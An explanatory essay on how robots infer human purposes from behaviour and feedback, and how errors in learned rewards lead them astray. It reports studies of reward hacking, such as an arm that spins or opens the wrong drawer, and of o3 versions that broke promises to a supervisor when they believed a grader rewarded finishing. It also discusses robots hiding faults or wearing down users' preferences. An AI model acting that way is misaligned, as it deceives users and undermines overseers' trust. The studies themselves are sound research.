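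Even a small change can have this effect. In the three-state example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough if the hand's potential is 12 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result for optimal and noisy-rational behaviour. However slightly the discount factor or the effects of actions change, some reward functions that fit the same behaviour will differ in the new setting as much as two reward functions can.

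This is the worst case, in which the robot considers every possible reward function. A robot that considers only "by colour" and "by type" can't mistakenly infer a shaped function, because neither of those is shaped, but a neural network that can represent almost any reward function could.

What a robot can infer also depends on whether the user makes mistakes. A user who never does shows the robot which policies are best but usually not how the others rank, and a clumsy robot needs that ranking to choose a second-best policy. Mistakes reveal the ranking because people make serious ones less often. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons of short clips reveal the reward for every possible step, while perfectly consistent answers reveal little more than an order. For example, if someone always prefers a whole pear to no pear, and no pear to a bruised one, the robot still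 can't tell whether they would accept a one in ten chance of bruising. The result for noisy comparisons depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model predicts.

Mixed feedback helps when one kind of evidence resolves an ambiguity that another leaves. In the three-state example, the robot could show two clips, one of fruit being picked up and one of it going into the bowl. Somebody with the true reward function would prefer the second clip, and somebody with the shaped function would prefer the first, provided they judged only what happened in each clip and not what it would lead to. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of evidence leave similar ambiguities when collected in a single setting, and suggest using several settings. Cao and colleagues had shown in 2021 that this reduces the ambiguity. For the pears, the robot would only need to watch the user somewhere they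 can choose between dropping a pear and lowering it gently.

### Rational people and their opposites

Varied settings don't help if the robot must also work out how rational its user is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, so the person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They then assume the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best evidence that behaviour could provide.

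Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a rational person with reward $R$ and a perfectly anti-rational one with reward $-R$ behave identically. A user who puts the green apple with the green pear may want matching colours and choose well, or may want mixed colours and always choose the worst option. A competent robot that believed the second explanation would mix the colours.

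The noisy-rational model has the same symmetry. Its predictions depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the values, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predictions unchanged. The model's inferences are sensible because its designer assumed that $\beta$ is positive, which no observation of behaviour could have established.

There are other absurd explanations. The user might have no preferences and simply happen to follow $\pi$, or might be rewarded for doing whatever they were about to do anyway. Scientists usually reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation:

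1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. "No preferences, just follows $\pi$" adds only a few instructions to that description, so it is among the shortest explanations.
3. Reversing the signs of $p$ and $R$ adds almost nothing, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally long.
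4. A realistic explanation has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish $R$ from $-R$. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't favor the realistic explanation either.

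The obvious solution is for the robot to make some assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and call these normative assumptions. People routinely judge what others want and often reach the same answer, so they must share some of these assumptions. The fruit robot can safely assume that users usually put fruit where they want it. It is less safe to assume that a user who eats biscuits every night and regrets it every morning is doing what they want. Whether the robot should keep the biscuits within reach depends on whether the eating or the regret is the mistake.

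Another reply is that biases make the best use of a person's limited time and thinking power, which would make people rational. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it would require people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

A robot can ask users what they want, but speaking is also behaviour, so a perfectly anti-rational user would say the opposite. An answer is evidence only if the robot assumes that people usually say what they mean. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and the methods for asking questions already depend on it.

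Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help a robot distinguish between purposes that lead to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in, either because she wants money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or because she wants Bob to win and has judged from his confidence that he will. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, a researcher could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. To do the same with a person, the researcher would have to know which brain activity represents the odds.

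Spizzirri objects that assuming a utility function and estimating its parameters moves the gap between what people do and what they value without closing it. The same choice could express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding. The objection is logically sound, but its practical importance depends on how often people's choices differ from their values. This probably happens rarely when people choose fruit and more often when they choose biscuits.

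### When the robot misunderstands how people choose

A robot can be right that its user is roughly rational but wrong about the details, for example if the user is short-sighted. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated grid in which a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom because they don't notice a larger one at the top. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. Later work notes that if the robot knows how a person is irrational, it can even learn more from them than from a perfect expert.

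People also act on limited knowledge. Suppose a user who wants the fruit sorted by colour puts a green apple beside a red one because they haven't noticed the green pear in the other bowl. A robot whose camera covers both bowls will take this as evidence that the user wants the fruit sorted by type. People also misjudge the effects of their actions, for example by underestimating inertia or overestimating their control over chance events. A robot that doesn't allow for these mistaken beliefs will assume that the user intended the results.

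Feedback has the same weakness when users see only part of what happened. Suppose a bowl of fruit containing a bruised pear is worth 0.5 to the user and one without is worth 1. The robot presents two bowls, each with a bruised pear, but in one the pear is hidden at the bottom. That bowl looks worth 1 to the user. If $\beta$ is 2, they will prefer it 73% of the time. A robot that assumes the user saw everything will learn that hiding a bruised pear is worth 0.5, and more comparisons will make it more certain of this.

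The purpose framework doesn't prevent this. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) links purposes to the world through what the user and the robot observe. A bowl of fruit with a hidden bruise looks the same to the user as a perfect one, so it counts as fulfilling the user's goal. A designer can reduce the problem by having the robot predict the user's answers from what the user could see, or by showing the user the bowl from every side. Neither method helps with something no camera records, such as the force that the simulated care robot applied to its patient's arm.

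### How much a small error costs

No model of human behaviour will ever be exact, and a robot with a nearly correct model can still infer a very wrong purpose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove this for continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who is almost indistinguishable from the robot's model but whose reward function is very different from the one the robot infers. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the actions in the demonstrations.

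Under further assumptions, the damage is bounded:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward setting and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the person's real policy $\pi^*$ differs from the model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Under this assumption, halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

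Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a person's false beliefs about what actions do, but this bound can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in those beliefs allows a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of up to 80, a very large divergence.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three simulated grids, they made the demonstrator short-sighted or overconfident about controlling chance events. Ten people then played a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the robot had to infer the pad's position. Players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gradually changed the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as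 the model improved, with no sudden jumps. But the robot only had to infer one number, and designers don't normally have an imitation of the real user to guide such improvements.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues against measuring the error in an inferred reward function by its distance from the true one. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the function greatly but doesn't change the person's preferences. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together but express opposite preferences. The paper's measure first removes differences that don't affect how policies are ranked. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order.

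| What the robot gets wrong about a noisy-rational user | Effect on the inferred reward, with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Reliability $\beta$ | None on the ranking of policies |
| Discount factor, by any amount | The error can reach 0.5 |
| What actions do, by any amount | The error can reach 0.5 |
| Small, arbitrary differences in behaviour | The error can come close to 1 |

The first row is consistent with the earlier warning about overestimating a user's precision. A robot with the wrong $\beta$ draws overconfident conclusions from a few actions but eventually ranks policies correctly. The proof for the last row relies on people who hardly care what happens. They behave almost randomly, so a slight change in their behaviour can reverse their apparent preference.

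Skalse and Abate also found a condition that is easier to apply. A robot using the noisy-rational model will eventually identify the best policies if, in every situation, its user chooses the best actions more often than any others. The user's mistakes can be distributed among the remaining actions in any way, whereas a model that assumes users are always optimal tolerates no mistakes. The user whose habit misplaces the green apple 60% of the time doesn't meet this condition. If the habit misplaced it only 40% of the time, the robot would eventually identify the best policies.

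The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, while Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and report the worst case. Designers can get closer to the optimistic case by restricting the reward functions the robot considers, but they then risk excluding the true one. Better models of people also help, but Shah and colleagues tried to learn such a model from data in 2019 and concluded, according to Hong and colleagues, that this is difficult without prior knowledge of people's biases.

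### High accuracy, wrong reward

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed how little this test can reveal. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch a patient's itch. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known reward function, so they knew exactly what the simulated user wanted. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

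| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so training the policy better wouldn't have helped. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was very weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the reward model had learned this correlation. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data never exceed 1, the error is at most 0.1 points and hardly affects the model's accuracy. But a robot that learns to spin at a speed of 50 gains 5 points from the same error.

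The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's face and sometimes past it, behind the head. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where moving forwards always brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model had learned "further forward is better" instead of "closer is better", and none of the comparisons could distinguish the two.

Tien and colleagues tested several possible causes:

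- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing measurements such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needed.
- **Noisy answers.** When the simulated user sometimes gave wrong answers, accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high but behaviour got much worse. In one test, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong. With such noise, more data seemed to make the result worse.
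- **Hidden information.** When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate was 4%. A policy that couldn't observe the food either, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.
- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved since the last contact and didn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements but never combined them correctly. Adding a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance dramatically.
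- **Network size.** Larger reward models didn't reliably lead to better behaviour.

More data did help in a simulated running task. The reward model misled the robot after 780 comparisons but was roughly right after 7,140, probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. In the three main tasks, the larger data sets contained more examples of the same kinds of behaviour, so they gave little information about spinning arms or spoons behind heads.

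One remedy is to penalise the robot for behaving unlike the training examples. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this, but the robot exploited the penalty too and did even worse. They suspect another form of the penalty could still work. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the robot learns, so that people can see the spinning arm and reject it, but the paper explores this only briefly.

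Liang and colleagues' 2026 results on failed attempts and Li and colleagues' 2026 results on new layouts also support using more varied examples. Neither set of results shows that a reward model will stay accurate when a robot searches hard for the model's mistakes.

A robot can learn the wrong purpose even when its reward function is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game, CoinRun, in which the player has to reach a coin that is always on the right during training. A program rewarded for getting the coin can learn to run to the right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A fruit robot that trained only in the banana kitchen could make the same mistake. Even if its reward correctly scored sorting by colour, it might learn to put apples together, and nobody would notice until it had to sort a green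 apple.

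## What happens when a robot acts on a wrong purpose

A robot whose purpose is slightly wrong can behave very badly. It looks for the behaviour that its reward function scores highest, and a behaviour can score highly because it is good or because of an error in the reward function. The more thoroughly the robot searches, the more behaviours it finds whose scores are too high.

### Why a small error grows

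Suppose the fruit robot's reward is the number of pieces it sorts per minute, and nobody thought to include bruising. At $v$ pieces per minute, its reward is $v$. But bruising reduces the value to the user by $0.1v^2$, so the true value is $v - 0.1v^2$.

| Pieces per minute | Value the robot expects | Cost of bruising | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
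| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

If the user demonstrated the task at one or two pieces per minute, the omission hardly mattered at that speed. As the robot speeds up to five pieces per minute, its score and the user's satisfaction both rise, so the reward function appears to work. Beyond five, the score keeps rising while satisfaction falls, and at 12 the user would be better off without the robot.

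Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose a robot compares 100 plans, each worth 0.5, and its estimates have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, but that plan is still worth 0.5. With ten plans, the highest estimate would be about 0.65 on average.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured this effect with Robometer, the general reward model described earlier. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, rewarding it according to Robometer's scores. For comparison, they trained other copies using the simulator's record of whether that drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm.

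| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen it rise. Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the problem. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, little better than chance, when the failed attempt opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

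Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the score while keeping the policy close to where it started:

$$p_\eta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r} \mid c\big]}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r} \mid c'\big]}$$

Here $p_0(c)$ is the share of the robot's initial attempts that end in outcome $c$, $r$ is the score of an attempt, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. When $\eta$ is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, attempts scored 0.32 on average, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong drawers 0.61, so training made both more common. If every attempt earned the average score for its outcome, an $\eta$ of 2 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

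Developers can apply this rule before training by running the initial policy a few hundred times, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In a block-stacking task, the rule flagged one of three arrangements. Training then raised the share of wrong blocks stacked from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two. However, the check covers only failures that somebody has thought to label, so it would miss bruising if nobody had thought of it.

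The researchers also found a fix, which was to put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place after each simulated attempt, render the pictures again and score the new pictures with Robometer. With this change, opening the wrong drawer scored 0.19 on average before training, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on the simulator's record. The method needs a simulator because people can't reset a real kitchen for each score.

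Errors in a reward model can also keep a robot from learning a task at all. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge success. The robot's score rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often rewarded it too early. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of error when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 assigned the maximum score to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by using three to ten demonstrations to rewrite the model's instruction before training began.

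Researchers have measured how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before the real result gets worse. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, calls this question "largely undeveloped" in robotics. It suggests scoring the robot at each stage of training with a panel of judges it has never trained on. If the robot's scores rise only with the judge used in training, it has probably learned to exploit that judge.

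### Working for approval

These robots exploited the reward model's mistakes without representing the model itself. A more capable robot could represent it and aim for approval directly. Suppose a user says "good" whenever the fruit bowls look right. One robot tries to produce sorted, undamaged fruit, and another tries to hear "good". As long as the user notices every fault, the two behave identically and receive the same praise, so training can't favour the first over the second. They differ only when the user can miss a fault, as when the second robot would place a bruised pear with the bruise facing down.

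Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this tendency in language models, not robots. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the model ignored the grader and followed its developers, the first copy would break promises less often than the second.

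The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
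|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Its harmless choices of coding style showed a similar pattern. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

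This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. It also may not apply to every robot, since a small network that has only learned to open drawers probably has no concept of a grader. But several systems described earlier use language models to interpret requests and plan, and those models could have the same tendency. More varied training wouldn't necessarily remove it, because a competent reward-seeker would score well on any task that is graded.

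### When the robot changes what the user wants

A robot can also raise its score by changing the user. Suppose the user wants fruit sorted by colour, but the robot often confuses colours in evening light and scores 0.6 a day. Sorting by type is easier for the robot, but the user would object for the first week and rate it −1 a day, then get used to it and rate it 0.9 a day. Over 30 days, the robot scores 18 by sorting by colour and 13.7 by sorting by type. Over 60 days, it scores 36 by colour and 40.7 by type. A robot that plans 60 days ahead therefore scores higher by wearing down the user's objections.

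*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases with a reward function that can change at each step, partly because of what the AI system does. A designer then has to decide which version of the user should judge the results, and the paper compares eight answers to that question.

| Whose preferences count | Difficulty |
|---|---|
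| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more freedom to influence the user |
| The user's at the start | The system holds the user to old wishes, even ones they have good reason to drop |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | The system can't help the user develop better ones, and may still influence them |
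| The user's at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's now, with no regard for the future | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system can't plan |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the user |
| Every set the user might come to have, so the system acts only if none of them would prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

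A robot that serves the preferences its user starts with can still serve the user badly, even though it gains nothing by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he had it. A system that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

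Shorter planning horizons help in the fruit example, where a robot that looks only 30 days ahead has no reason to change the user. They can also make things worse, because a system that ignores the future will choose clickbait, which raises clicks today but destroys trust later. The examples are deliberately simple. They assume that the system knows every preference the user might have, so better inference can't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

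### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Asking when unsure and accepting being switched off both help a robot that knows it may be wrong. A robot that takes a written reward function literally has no such doubt. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. The designer was thinking of particular situations, so the evidence covers only those. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the intended one, they assume

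$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi_{\tilde r}\big]\Big)$$

where $\xi$ is the path a robot would take in the designer's test environment if it followed $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. Designers probably write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they tested them. Two intended rewards that value that behaviour equally, relative to the alternatives there, remain equally plausible.

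Suppose a designer tested the fruit robot on a worktop with no wine glasses. The robot is then used on a worktop covered in them, where a short route through the glasses earns 1 point for speed. The robot can't tell from the test whether knocking a glass is worth −10, 0 or +10, so the short route could be worth −9, 1 or 11. The detour is worth 0 in every case. The average for the short route is 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes through the glasses. Uncertainty protects the glasses only if the robot plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case.

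Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The designer wrote the reward for maps where the robot crossed dirt and grass to reach a target, but the new maps also contained lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when the designer based the reward on labels from a program that classified terrain, because the program labelled the lava as a familiar terrain.

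The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. A home is full of new things, so a robot that avoided them all would be of little use. The researchers expect that it will need to ask follow-up questions. The method also fails if none of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the intended one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment, which the robot combines as evidence of the intended one. This reduced the designers' work and led to better behaviour. For the fruit robot, it would be easier to write one rule for the banana kitchen and another for the pear kitchen than a single rule for both, and the robot would learn more from the two rules than from the banana kitchen's rule alone.

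### Showing the user what the robot has learned

Users can catch a wrong purpose early if they can predict what the robot will do. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) reversed inverse reinforcement learning, so that the person infers the robot's reward function from its behaviour. The robot picks the examples that should make its true objective seem most probable to the person. For a self-driving car, a tight merge shows much more than an empty road, where cautious and aggressive cars both stay in their lane.

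To teach people its objective through examples, a robot needs a model of how people learn from them. A computer watching a simulated car can rule out every objective under which the car's path isn't perfect, but people can't see such small differences. In a user study, examples chosen using one model that allowed for this helped people predict the car's behaviour in new situations significantly better than examples chosen using a model of perfect inference. Other such models brought no improvement. The best results came from also showing every strategy the car might use, such as braking to merge behind another car as well as cutting in front.

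A fruit robot should therefore show its user a kitchen with sorted pears rather than one with sorted bananas, but the user still has to notice what is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that instead tells the user what it is unsure about. It looks for features that varied widely across the demonstrations, such as distance from a laptop. The user may not care about that distance, or may have forgotten to control it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot act.

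### Reversible actions and fixed limits

A robot that might be wrong can start with actions the user can undo. Suppose it is 88% sure of the right action. If having to move a misplaced apple back is a loss of 0.1 to the user, the expected loss from acting is 0.012. If wrongly throwing away a pear is a loss of 3, the expected loss is 0.36, 30 times as much. Starting with reversible actions works only if the user notices the mistake in time. Some harms look reversible at each step, but a user who slowly gets used to the wrong arrangement may never ask for the old one back.

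Designers can also place safety needs above every mission, so that no score can outweigh them. A limit on force would have stopped the simulated care robot from pressing so hard on its patient's arm, whatever its reward function. Such limits work even when the robot doesn't know what the user wants, but they cover only dangers the designer foresaw. A robot can also obey all of them and still sort fruit by the wrong rule.

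A crude limit can also block good behaviour. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward to any attempt that moved an object the instruction hadn't named. This failed in the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Safety limits can also affect what the robot learns. In their later study of questions, Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real arm would have needed a safety filter. Such a filter lets people see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models adjusted on that data give too much reward to behaviour that people would reject. A robot with good safety limits may therefore learn less about why the limits matter, which becomes dangerous if one fails.

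### Accepting some misalignment

In October 2026, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argued that no combination of methods can align an open-ended learning robot fully with human values. Their paper comes from the PILLAR-Robots project, and one of its authors, Richard Duro, helped to develop the purpose framework. They give four reasons:

- Nobody has clear authority to choose the values for everyone.
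- A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, and a long one contains conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

These reasons apply more strongly to a general household assistant than to a machine that only sorts fruit for one person. Van Lier and colleagues also argue that aligning a robot as closely as possible isn't enough, because it might still learn something unacceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground, where the builder limits the height and softens the ground because children will fall.

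Residual risk is the risk that remains after all precautions, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge it acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions for acceptability. The risk must be limited, which depends on its probability and severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. It must be justified to the people who bear it, since even a small risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on care-home residents. The judgement must also stay open to revision as new problems appear.

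Their framework introduces a robot in four stages:

| Stage | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers test the robot, make it tolerate faults, remove misleading features such as eyes that can't see, and document what they don't know |
| Context alignment | Specialists, regulators, ethicists and others list possible incidents in a particular setting, then approve the robot, reject it or set conditions |
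| Normative alignment | The robot learns in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, in a gradually expanding area, while several overseers phase out unwanted behaviour |
| Individual alignment | The robot learns a private user's wishes within the limits set earlier, backed by licences, insurance and a team that can remove faulty robots |

The fruit robot might work in a staff canteen before anyone could take it home. The canteen's staff would decide what it may learn, and those limits would still apply in private kitchens. People already live with animals in a similar way. Nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do, but its body, training and surroundings keep its behaviour within a range familiar enough to manage.

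The strongest objection to the framework is its own argument against full alignment. Somebody must appoint the experts who decide which risks other people should bear, and those experts must weigh one group's convenience against another's safety. The limits on learning also work only if engineers can encode them. For example, a rule against moving fragile objects fails if the robot can't recognise a vase. Van Lier and colleagues distrust planning based on imagined scenarios because nobody knows how probable those scenarios are, yet they ask experts to estimate the likelihood of every incident on their list.

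The best reply is that approving one robot for one canteen is a smaller and easier decision than choosing values for everyone, and the experts can withdraw their approval. However, the framework has not yet been tested in a trial, and it does not specify who would oversee the stages. Withdrawal also depends on somebody reporting the harm, and users may see nothing to report if a robot has gradually changed what they want.
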